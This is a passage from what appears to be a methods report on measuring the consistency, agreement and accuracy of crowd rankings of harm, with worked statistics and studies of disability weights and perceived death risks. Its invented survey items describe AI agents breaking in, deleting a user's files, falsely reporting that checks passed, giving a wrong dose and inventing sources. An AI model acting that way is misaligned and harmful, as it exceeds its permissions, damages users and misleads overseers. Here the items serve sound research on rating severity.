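Five items form ten sets of three. Every set that is not circular contains one item that beats the other two, and an item with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 sets. The number of circular triads is therefore

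*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *w*(*w* − 1)/2 = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2

The two are A, B, C and A, E, C. The largest possible number is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 when *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 when it is even, which gives 5 here. *Kendall's coefficient of consistence*, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, is 1 minus the actual number divided by the largest possible number:

ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6

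A coefficient of 1 means no circular triads, and 0 means as many as possible. With so few items, 0.6 is very weak evidence about the rater. Both of her circular triads depend on one answer, C over A, and reversing it would raise the coefficient to 1. A rater who answered by tossing a coin would make each triad circular a quarter of the time, averaging 2.5 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5. Such a rater would reach 0.6 or better in 47 per cent of attempts.

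Eight items give a much better test and need 28 pairs, about as many as each rater answers in the example survey. A rater who guesses every answer produces an average of 14 circular triads, out of a possible 20, and rarely fewer than seven. But if the software draws 30 pairs at random from the 276 pairs of a 24-item list, each rater will answer all three pairs in only about two triads. Over 300 raters that makes about 700 triads, enough to compare the whole group's share of circular triads with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. To judge individuals, the researcher has to give each rater every pair from a small set of items.

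A careful rater can still give circular answers. She may find three behaviours nearly equal, or she may pick A over B because more people suffer, B over C because the loss is permanent, and C over A because C involves deceit. Conversely, a rater who always picks the longer description will never produce a circular triad, so a perfect coefficient doesn't show that she understood the items.

### Agreement between raters

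*Kendall's W* measures agreement when every rater has ranked the same full list. It uses the sum of the ranks that each item received. If the raters agree, some items collect low ranks and others high ones, so the sums are far apart. If they disagree, the sums are similar. Here are three invented raters:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
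| Deleted files | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| False report | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong language | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5. The squared distances from it add up to 35, which we can call *S*. With *m* raters and *n* items,

*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)] = 420/540 ≈ 0.78

*W* ranges from 0, when all the items have the same rank sum, to 1, when all the raters give the same order. If *m* raters rank at random, *W* averages 1/*m*, which is 0.33 for three raters. A moderate *W* from a few raters is therefore weak evidence of agreement.

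*Krippendorff's alpha* is more suitable for a pairwise survey because raters don't all need to judge the same things. It accepts categories, ranks or scores, as long as at least two people have judged each thing that it compares. The formula is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the main example, the raters split 70–30, 60–40 and 80–20, so two raters picked at random disagree on a pair 41 per cent of the time on average. By chance they would disagree 50 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.41/0.50 = 0.18.

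The chance figure depends on how the researcher codes the answers. If she codes an answer as 1 whenever the rater picks the item that comes first alphabetically, 70 per cent of the codes are 1. Codes drawn at random from that mix would disagree only 42 per cent of the time, so alpha falls almost to zero even though the raters' answers haven't changed. She can avoid this by randomly choosing which item in each pair counts as 1.

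Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative when raters agree less than chance would predict. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) wrongly describes 0 as perfect disagreement, but its comparison of formats is useful. Online workers who assessed students' short answers reached an alpha of 0.66 and 73 per cent accuracy with categories, and an alpha of 0.80 and 86 per cent accuracy with comparisons. The paper calls any alpha above 0.6 substantial. That standard is reasonable for marking answers as right or wrong, but people can disagree about severity without anyone being mistaken.

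Raters' own inconsistency also limits how often they can agree with one another. Haagsma and colleagues' respondents repeated their answers 75 per cent of the time. Two people with identical views and that repeat rate would agree with each other only 75 per cent of the time. In a survey with a similar repeat rate, the researcher should therefore compare the 59 per cent agreement with 75 per cent rather than 100 per cent.

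Raters also disagree more about some items in a list than others. For PLURIHARMS, Li and colleagues had a language model write requests at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0 to 1. They chose mostly borderline requests, with 64 per cent at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and 2 per cent at the two ends. People's scores varied most between levels 0.4 and 0.8. One contested request was for the tools that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. This pattern arises partly because scores that average near 0 or 100 have little room to vary, but people probably do disagree more about borderline cases.

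Features of the requests explained 27 per cent of the variation in scores. Raters gave higher scores to direct dangers, such as crime and harm to children, than to psychological and social harm. Raters' traits explained 2 per cent of the variation when taken separately, and 7 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits, such as politics together with experience of online abuse. The remaining variation must include both differences in values that the survey did not record and the changeable answers that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

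To see which individuals depart from the rest, researchers who fit a Bradley–Terry model can calculate each rater's *infit*:

infit = Σ(result − *p*)² / Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

The result is 1 or 0, and *p* is the model's predicted probability of a 1. An infit near 1 means the rater gave about as many surprising answers as the model predicts. Suppose a rater compares ten pairs, and in each pair the model gives one item a 90 per cent chance of being chosen. Choosing the other item once gives an infit of 1.0, and doing so three times gives 2.8. A high infit can mean carelessness or unusual values, so it is a reason to read the rater's answers but not to delete them.

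Good reliability across a group doesn't prove that the raters were careful. In *Howzat?* (2024), participants compared programming hints for beginners, and the reliability of the four scales ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. But the participants' speed suggested that they had not fully read most of the hints.

### Whether a new crowd would give the same order

The direct test of consistency is to repeat the survey with new people. *Split-half reliability* is a cheaper substitute. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two halves, calculates the scores separately in each, and correlates the two sets. She repeats this with 100 or more random splits and reports the median correlation. Splitting raters rather than answers is important because if one person's answers land in both halves, her quirks will raise the correlation.

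Each half has only half the raters, so the result understates the reliability of the full group. The *Spearman–Brown formula* corrects for this. If *r* is the reliability of one rater or one group, the reliability of *k* times as many is

*rₖ* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For two halves, *k* is 2, so a split-half correlation of 0.70 becomes 1.4/1.7 = 0.82. Kinnear and colleagues note that the formula's rationale comes from tests made up of questions, but found that it also works reasonably well for comparisons.

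The formula follows from dividing each rater's scores into a part that all raters share and a part of her own. If the shared part makes up a fraction *r* of the variance, averaging over *k* raters leaves it intact and divides the rest by *k*. When *r* is 0.2, the reliability of the average rises like this:

| Raters | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 36 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

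If the scores of any two raters correlate at 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average scores of 50 raters a reliability of 50 × 0.2/(1 + 49 × 0.2) = 10/10.8, or 0.93. A second group of 50 would give nearly the same averages. Average scores can therefore be stable even when individuals disagree widely, so a reliability of 0.93 does not show that people agree about which behaviours are worse. Adding raters also does not remove an error that most of them share.

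Many studies instead report *scale separation reliability*, which adaptive pairing inflates. It is the variance of the items' scores minus their average squared standard error, divided by the variance. If the variance is 1 and the average squared error is 0.2, the result is 0.8. Adding some trivial behaviours and some catastrophic ones might double the variance and raise the result to 0.9, without making the order of the behaviours in between any clearer.

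Across Kinnear and colleagues' 101 datasets, the median was 0.91 for scale separation reliability and 0.79 for split-half reliability. In one study with nine novice judges, they were 0.76 and 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that scale separation reliability may be too high when raters work from different underlying orders. That is a serious risk in a severity survey, so split-half reliability is the better choice.

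*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) found, using 49 educational assessments, that a scale separation reliability of 0.70 needs 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 needs 26 to 37. Because each comparison involves two items, a list of 24 would need 120 to 168 comparisons in total for 0.70 and 312 to 444 for 0.90.

These numbers are probably too low for severity. Teachers who compare essays largely agree on what a good essay is. Kinnear and colleagues' collection also includes lay tastings of coffee, ice cream and pizza, where reliability stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. People like different foods, and each taster made only three to five comparisons. Raters presumably agree less about severity than teachers do about essays, but more than tasters do about food. *Alternative Strategies for Active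 Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) argues against any fixed number of comparisons and suggests basing reliability on how uncertain the ranks are. The ranges of ranks described in the previous section do this for a severity list.

### Lay judgements of ill health

The largest collection of lay severity comparisons comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to add up the harm done by every disease. The study uses a *disability weight* for each state of ill health, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recounts that ten health experts produced the first large set of weights in 1996, and that critics objected to relying on so few people. As Haagsma and colleagues describe, Joshua Salomon and colleagues replaced that set in 2012 with weights based on comparisons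 by 30,230 people from 167 countries. Salomon's team combined an open web survey with household samples in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and concluded that people in very different cultures judged health states similarly.

Other researchers disputed the weights for some conditions, including loss of vision, and questioned whether the evidence showed as much international agreement as the study suggested. The web respondents were also unusual, since 93 per cent had higher education.

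Haagsma and colleagues' own survey supports the claim of similarity within Europe. Its 30,660 respondents were selected to match their countries' populations by age, sex and education. Scores from the four countries correlated at 0.86 to 0.94, even though individuals gave the same answer to a repeated question only three times in four. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* reports another survey in four European countries, and its weights also correlated highly with the earlier ones.

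High correlations are easier to obtain on a list that runs from mild anaemia to severe multiple sclerosis, and they can occur despite large differences on single items. Symptomatic HIV before AIDS had a weight of 0.35 in the European survey and 0.19 in the global one, while a recent pelvic fracture had weights of 0.21 and 0.39 respectively. The four European countries also do not represent the world. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) surveyed a poor community in Cape Town because it was unclear whether the global weights reflected the preferences of people like its residents.

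Some results are consistent but strange. European respondents gave profound intellectual disability a weight of 0.21, well below chronic back pain at 0.37 to 0.40. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that people asked which of two persons is healthier may not regard a disability as ill health. If so, adding raters would only confirm the result, and the question put to them needs to change.

The same respondents did poorly on a harder question, which asked whether more good was done by a programme that prevented 1,000 rapidly fatal illnesses or one that prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 cases of a lifelong illness. Raising the number of lifelong cases from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share choosing the second programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the question may be unsuitable for online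 surveys of the public. Consistency therefore depends partly on the question, so a researcher who changes the question has to measure consistency again.

### Harmful content in eight countries

Lay people in different countries agree less about online content. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person saw 33 of 66 types of content. For each type, they stated how much to fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers put everyone's amounts on a common scale, then averaged the two answers to get a severity score.

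Correlations between the countries' rankings ranged from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. The countries agreed most about the top and bottom of the list. The rank of "engagement abuse", such as clickbait, never varied by more than one place. "Minor sexualization" and "self injury depiction" each varied by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest, and 18 types varied by at least 33. Jiang and colleagues sort the countries into five clusters, but these are poorly separated, scoring only 0.13 on a measure where 1 is ideal.

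Some of the movement is probably noise. Each type of content received about 100 ratings per country, and types with similar averages can swap many places by chance, particularly in the middle of a long list. The question format also mattered. American raters scored the most severe type almost 15 times as high as the mildest when they named sums of money, but only 1.9 times as high when they rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. A five-point scale leaves little space between severe items, so small errors can more easily change their order.

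### Language models as substitute raters

Language models can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, but they should be judged by whether they reproduce the human order. They often agree with one another, which makes them look reliable but doesn't show that their order matches the human one.

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judgements of harm. Seventeen pairs of graduate students judged the harmfulness of three small models' replies to each of 984 prompts, and three larger models did the same. The researchers measured agreement with *rank-biased overlap*, which runs from 0 to 1. The large models' agreement with the students was 0.53 to 0.60, and their agreement with each other was 0.70 to 0.79. They also judged fewer replies harmful than the students did. Even random orderings of three replies overlap somewhat, so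 the differences between these scores are more informative than their absolute size.

Two of the researchers also rated the replies to 85 of the prompts, and they agreed more with the students (0.66) than with any model (0.44 to 0.57). But on the same prompts, the best model agreed with the students slightly more (0.67) than the researchers did. The evidence against the models is therefore moderate. It concerns GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, and newer models may perform differently.

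The Spearman–Brown formula is especially misleading when the raters are language models. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had two models judge six pieces of advice for each of 300 situations. On criteria other than quality, the models' judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared answers directly and at 0.36 when they scored each answer separately. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 1.6 comparisons or seven separate scores. But the comparisons matched the majority of human raters only 73 per cent of the time. More calls to the models could make their ranking more repeatable without bringing it closer to the human one, because the models may share the same errors.

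Before using a model in place of human raters, a researcher should collect human answers for part of the list and split those raters into two halves. If the model's ranking correlates with one half's ranking about as well as the other half's does, the model is a reasonable stand-in for the average rater on items of that kind, but it still cannot show how widely people disagree. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali) collects judgements from both people and a model, partly because a model alone cannot capture the experience of those affected.

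### Publishing separate orders for groups

A researcher who publishes a separate ranking for each group, as the previous section recommends, should choose the groups before seeing the data. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch people and used rank correlations to compare respondents with different characteristics.

Noise within each group of raters lowers the correlation between the groups' scores, so a low correlation does not by itself show that the groups disagree. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities. If younger and older raters' scores correlate at 0.72, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.72/√(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85, so noise accounts for nearly half of the gap between the original correlation and 1.

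A single correlation also does not show which items the groups rank differently, so the report needs a table of those items. In this invented example, 150 raters under 40 and 150 aged 40 or over each compare all ten pairs of the five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Win share, under 40 | Rank | Win share, 40 and over | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: wrong dose | 0.85 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.02 |
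| A: break-in | 0.52 | 3 | 0.68 | 2 | +0.16 |
| B: deleted files | 0.63 | 2 | 0.44 | 3 | −0.19 |
| C: false report | 0.35 | 4 | 0.38 | 4 | +0.03 |
| E: invented source | 0.15 | 5 | 0.17 | 5 | +0.02 |

The standard error of each difference is about 0.04, allowing for repeated answers by the same person. The shifts in A and B are therefore real, while the other three could easily be due to chance. With 24 items and several groups, some large differences will appear by chance. To allow for this, the researcher can shuffle the group labels among the raters a thousand times and record the largest difference in each shuffle. An observed difference larger than 95 per cent of these is unlikely to be due to chance.

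Before attributing a shift to values, it is worth asking a few people in each group what they thought the item meant. Younger raters might assume the deleted photos in B were the only copies of someone's childhood, while older raters might assume the family had prints. Rewriting the item would settle that kind of disagreement. If the difference remains, a combined order would put A second and B third, which would misrepresent everyone under 40 who ranked them the other way. The researcher can still publish a single list for readers who need one, with D first, C fourth, E last, and A and B marked as disputed.

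## What tests against known outcomes have found

Raters can give the same answers when asked again, agree with one another and still be wrong. To check their accuracy, researchers need recorded outcomes to compare the answers with. Most of the available tests use causes of death, because governments publish the totals.

People in these tests judged how many deaths each cause accounts for, which reflects frequency or total harm rather than severity. Asthma, for example, kills more people than lightning, even though a lightning strike is more likely to be fatal than a case of asthma. The tests therefore show how well a crowd can rank familiar dangers by death toll, but they are only indirect evidence of how well it would rank AI behaviours by severity.

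### Judging which cause kills more people

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death. For each pair, they asked participants which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen US resident in the next year. They took the correct answers from official statistics. The participants were 111 people who answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's campus newspaper and 77 local members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group the researchers considered unusually well informed.

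The students were right 71 per cent of the time and the League members 77 per cent. The table groups the pairs by the ratio of deaths from the more common cause to deaths from the less common one. It leaves out five pairs involving smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States.

| True ratio | Pairs | Students' correct answers | League members' correct answers | Pairs that most students got right |
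|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 22 | 50% | 51% | 8 |
| 1.9 to 2.4 | 11 | 58% | 65% | 8 |
| About 5 | 10 | 75% | 83% | 10 |
| About 10 | 10 | 73% | 81% | 10 |
| 15 to 22 | 11 | 76% | 85% | 10 |
| About 50 | 10 | 80% | 83% | 9 |
| About 100 | 10 | 82% | 87% | 9 |
| About 1,000 | 7 | 86% | 91% | 7 |
| 8,000 or more | 10 | 95% | 98% | 10 |

When one cause killed less than twice as many people as the other, participants did no better than chance. They also made some large errors on pairs with very different death tolls. Most thought botulism was a more likely cause of death than lightning, which killed 52 times as many people. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of students and 23 per cent of League members judged strokes the more likely cause of death.

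The two groups made similar errors, which correlated at 0.90 after allowing for the true ratio. A researcher who checked only whether the second group reproduced the first group's answers would have found strong agreement and missed these shared errors.

### Which causes people over- and underestimated

A wrong answer about a pair doesn't show which of the two causes the person misjudged. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore asked other students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. As a reference point, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The table shows some of that group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few huge guesses). The last column is each estimate divided by what the students' general trend would predict for a cause of that frequency.

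| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Pregnancy, childbirth and abortion | 451 | 1,932 | 3.0 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.8 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
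| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

The estimates are much closer together than the true figures. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' estimates for the two differ by a factor of only 68. The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. This compression would not change the ranking if it affected every cause in the same way.

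The departures from the trend change how the causes rank. Students estimated many more deaths from homicide than from diabetes, though diabetes killed twice as many people. They underestimated both, but diabetes by far more. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes above the trend were mostly sensational, while those below it were mostly "quiet killers".

### Memory, newspapers and regression to the mean

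Their main explanation was that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the *availability heuristic*. News coverage could make some examples easier to recall. Over 184 days, the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. The students' estimates also tended to be further above their overall trend for causes with more coverage.

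A second possible explanation is that some people judged how deadly each cause was rather than how many deaths it led to. Asthma and smallpox vaccination are common but seldom fatal, and the estimates for both fell below the trend. However, separate ratings of how deadly each cause is were almost uncorrelated with the errors in the direct estimates.

Warning people about these influences did not help. One group read an explanation of the likely biases and tried to avoid them, but did no better than earlier participants. In another experiment, participants saw earlier answers that were badly wrong and tried to improve on them. Those who had read the explanation got closer to the truth 54 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who hadn't. Warning raters about a shared bias in the instructions probably won't remove it from a severity ranking.

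Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested rival explanations on German students, using the original pairs as well as pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases. Each explanation gave every danger a number, such as how many cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, or how often newspapers mentioned it. If the two numbers in a pair are *a* and *b*, the predicted share of people who choose the first is

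*a*/(*a* + *b*)

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the number as the item's strength.

Two explanations fitted best overall, about equally well. In one, students recalled cases among people they knew. In the other, their estimates were the true frequencies, each moved 10 per cent of the way towards the average. This movement, called *regression to the mean*, happens whenever people's knowledge of frequencies is noisy. It explains why the estimates in the table are too close together without assuming that people pay special attention to dramatic causes. But moving every estimate by the same proportion can't reverse the order of two causes, so regression doesn't explain why students put homicide above diabetes.

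Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, re-examined the role of the news by reanalysing the 1978 data together with later German and Swiss data on the same causes of death. The media gave too much attention to dramatic causes in all three countries, although the German evidence was weak on one of two measures of drama. People overestimated dramatic causes only in the American data. Across all three datasets, their judgements followed the deaths they could recall in their own social circles, and there was evidence against a separate link with media coverage.

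This seriously challenges the popular claim that news coverage distorts people's sense of which dangers are common. It doesn't settle the matter, because only three datasets measured both judgements and coverage, and they come from different countries and decades. The other datasets Pachur found measured only judgements, and in most of them people again did not consistently overestimate how common dramatic causes were. Pachur looked only at frequency, and allows that the media may still affect how risky something feels.

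### Friedman's 100 risks

Friedman's survey of 3,000 Americans is the largest of these tests, and it shows what happens when the question moves from deaths to public spending. The list contained all 69 risks that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, plus others that might kill many, such as war and asteroid collisions. There were nine questions, each about which of two risks ranked higher:

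- which the federal government should spend more money to reduce
- which should receive an extra $1 billion
- which did more harm to Americans last year
- which killed more Americans last year
- which is more unfair to the people it harms
- which the government has more responsibility to reduce
- which could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year
- which is more likely to get worse
- which worries the respondent more

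Each person answered four of the nine, chosen at random, with 15 pairs for each.

The order by perceived deaths was fairly accurate. Win shares correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of actual deaths, and respondents got 72 per cent of the individual comparisons right. Only 8 per cent of respondents were right less than half the time. Party affiliation and college education made no detectable difference to accuracy. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher for each standard deviation of skill at using scientific evidence.

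Even so, the ranking has some large errors. By Friedman's figures, opioids killed about 35,000 Americans a year and falls about 33,000, but respondents ranked opioids 6th for deaths and falls 37th. Alzheimer's disease killed more people than opioids but ranked 27th.

Spending priorities followed a very different order. The table gives ranks out of 100, where 1 means the most deaths, unfairness or responsibility, or the highest priority.

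| Risk | Deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government's responsibility | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 51 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Child abuse | 29 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Motorcycle accidents | 28 | 84 | 72 | 79 |
| Falls | 37 | 96 | 99 | 94 |
| Artificial intelligence | 96 | 93 | 69 | 88 |

Respondents thought child abuse and motorcycle accidents killed similar numbers of people, yet ranked them 75 places apart as spending priorities. They gave terrorism a high priority even though they ranked it near the middle for deaths. Perceived harm alone explained 33 per cent of the variation in priorities, and adding unfairness and responsibility raised this to 83 per cent. When the analysis also included worry, disaster potential, long-term growth and the type of risk, the coefficient for harm was 0.11, compared with 0.41 for unfairness and 0.34 for responsibility.

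The pattern held among Republicans and Democrats, although they disagreed about particular risks such as climate change, which was the 6th priority for Democrats and the 69th for Republicans. Friedman cautions that these are correlations, and that people may call a risk unfair to justify spending they already favour. But the survey shows that a mismatch between priorities and deaths is poor evidence of ignorance. If a crowd ranks AI behaviours by priority and the order doesn't match recorded harm, the raters may still know the facts.

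Respondents ranked artificial intelligence 96th for deaths in the past year, which was sensible because the survey took place between 2017 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. They also ranked it 97th for the harm it could do in a disastrous year, but that ranking could not be checked against death statistics.

### Why a crowd can beat its members

Averaging cancels much of people's individual error, though not the errors they share. Among the students told about motor vehicle accidents, a typical student's estimates correlated at 0.66 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale, while the group's averages correlated at 0.89.

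Majority votes can improve accuracy in the same way. If 111 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a pair, and answer independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' study, the majority of students was right on 85 of the 106 pairs, or 80 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the average student. The best student scored 84 per cent, but nobody could have identified that person without knowing the answers. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, the majority was right on 83 per cent of pairs, compared with about 72 per cent for the average participant.

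A crowd can also be less accurate than its average member. If each of the 111 people has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Something like this happened with the 22 closest pairs in the first table, where the average student got half right but the majority got only 8 right. The true differences were small, so shared misconceptions decided which way most students leaned, and recruiting more students would have made the wrong answers look more certain.

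This matters for a severity ranking because researchers usually want the crowd to separate neighbouring items. A good overall score may come almost entirely from pairs that hardly anyone could get wrong.

### Why a wide range makes a high correlation easier

Lichtenstein and colleagues found correlations of around 0.9 between people's average estimates of how often various causes of death occur and the true frequencies. They called these correlations "deceptive" because the frequencies covered a range of almost a million to one. With a range that wide, someone who can only tell very common causes from very rare ones, such as cancer from botulism, can still give estimates that correlate highly with the true frequencies.

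The effect is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true values on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten, and let *e* be the standard deviation of the errors. If errors don't depend on the true value, the correlation is

*r* = *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²)

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, so estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten. If the true values are spread evenly over five factors of ten, *s* is 1.44 and the correlation is 0.82. If they are spread over a single factor of ten, *s* is 0.29 and the correlation falls to 0.28, even though the raters are just as accurate.

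Hertwig and colleagues found the same effect of distance. Participants judged 68 per cent of the cancer pairs correctly, where the more common disease typically had 3.5 times as many new cases as the other. For infectious diseases, where the typical ratio was 72, they were right 81 per cent of the time. But in the team's second study, accuracy on infectious diseases was only 62 per cent, even though the typical ratio was 37.

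Researchers who test a severity ranking against outcomes should therefore report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs, as in the first table. If the list includes a few trivial behaviours to make the survey easier, recalculating the correlation without them also helps. If a ranking agrees with the records only because wrong language came last and a fatal wrong dose came first, that agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is accurate.

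### Software vulnerabilities: severity without likelihood

Computer security has a large severity ranking that experts made partly by comparison. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. It records the features of a flaw, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, in a short string of codes called a *vector*. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists the steps by which the designers of version 4 arrived at its scores:

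1. They sorted 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups that the system treats as equivalent.
2. Experts compared vectors representing the groups.
3. The designers used these comparisons to calculate an order from least to most severe.
4. Experts decided where in that order to draw the lines between labels such as "high" and "critical", keeping them compatible with the labels of earlier versions.

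Grouping made the task feasible, because fifteen million vectors would form more than 100 trillion pairs, while 270 groups form 36,315. However, a flaw's place in the order then depends on how well one vector represents its whole group. The fourth step requires a separate judgement, since an order doesn't show where "critical" should begin. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the line at 9.0. Because the experts chose the lines to suit the earlier labels, agreement between old and new labels is not independent evidence that either is right.

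Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested how well the version 3 formula captures the opinions of the experts who maintain the system. This is a reasonable test of the formula, but it can't show whether those opinions match the harm that attacks cause.

NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute, describes CVSS as a measure of severity and says it "is not a measure of risk". A mismatch between CVSS scores and records of which flaws attackers have used therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. For example, attackers could use a mild flaw in a browser on a billion phones far more often than a grave one in a program on 50 machines.

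Severity rankings can also change the outcomes they are tested against. If companies repair the highest-scoring flaws first, attackers have fewer chances to use them, so a flaw correctly scored as severe may have few recorded attacks. A fairer test would compare scores with the damage per attack, only for flaws that attackers had used. Similarly, a developer who considers an AI behaviour grave may block it before it causes many incidents, so a low incident count doesn't show that the crowd overrated its severity.

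### What made lay orders accurate, and whether it holds for AI

Familiarity seems to have helped a lot. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations, and asked which was more common. The judged and true ratios correlated at 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, compared with 0.69 for the students' judgements of causes of death. People read thousands of words a day, meet workers fairly often and rarely encounter a death. The words also covered a wider range than the occupations, which would raise the correlation for words somewhat.

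The choice of causes also helped, because Lichtenstein and colleagues left out obscure causes and those whose yearly totals fluctuated widely. The table compares the conditions in the death studies with those for AI behaviours. Its last column is a judgement, since no equivalent test of AI behaviours appears to exist.

| Condition | Causes of death | AI behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Raters know of cases | Most people know someone who has died of cancer or heart disease | Many chatbot users have seen an invented fact, but few know a victim of an agent's break-in |
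| Cases are visible | Doctors record a cause, and families usually learn it | A false report that checks passed looks the same as a true one |
| Differences are large | Majorities were mostly right once the ratio reached about 5 | Probably true of the two ends of a list, but not of neighbours |
| Rates are stable | Totals changed little from year to year | A new model or permission setting can change them within months |
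| One outcome counts | Deaths | Lost files, money and privacy have no common unit |

Lay people are therefore poorly placed to judge how often AI behaviours occur or how much total harm they do. They may be able to judge failures that users can see, such as invented sources, but they have few cases of their own for hidden behaviours and would have to rely on news reports or guess.

Judging severity requires less of this knowledge. If an item states that an agent deleted 200 family photos and that the user has no copies, a rater needs to understand the loss and compare it with other losses, but she doesn't need to know how often this happens. Her own experience may be enough if the item describes the consequence in terms she knows. It is less likely to be enough when the consequences are technical or delayed.

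The death studies tested how well people judge frequency, not severity. The closest evidence on severity is Gottlieb and colleagues' ranking of drug side effects, described in the first section, which correlated at 0.53 with death rates. This is lower than Friedman's 0.82, but it doesn't show that people judge severity less well than frequency. Friedman's risks ranged from none to hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, which made a high correlation easier to reach.

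## Checking an AI ranking against incident records

Governments count deaths, but nobody keeps an equivalent count of the harm from AI behaviours. A researcher who wants to test a severity ranking therefore has to build the outcome data from incident records, deciding which incidents to include and how to measure their harm. If she makes these decisions after comparing the ranking with the records, she can make the ranking look better or worse than it is, even unintentionally.

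### A test with five behaviours

The researcher should therefore publish the order first, along with the records she will use, the period they cover and her measure of harm. Suppose lay raters have ranked the five behaviours from the section on consistency, from worst to mildest, as D (the wrong dose), A (the break-in), B (the deleted files), C (the false report) and E (the invented source).

The measure of harm has to match the question that the raters answered. It should be the average harm per incident if they judged which behaviour is worse when it happens, and the total harm per year if they judged which does more harm in a year. The two measures can differ greatly. Harm here includes the costs of medical treatment, lost data and repairs.

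| Behaviour | Incidents | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: wrong dose | 4 | $90,000 | $360,000 |
| B: deleted files | 60 | $8,000 | $480,000 |
| C: false report | 30 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| A: break-in | 5 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| E: invented source | 400 | $400 | $160,000 |

The order by average cost is D, B, C, A, E. The lay order matches it on eight of the ten pairs, differing only in placing the break-in above the deleted files and the false report, so Kendall's tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The order by total cost is B, D, E, C, A. The lay order matches it on only five pairs, so tau is 0. A researcher who tested this severity ranking against total cost would conclude that it was worthless, although the raters did fairly well on the question they answered.

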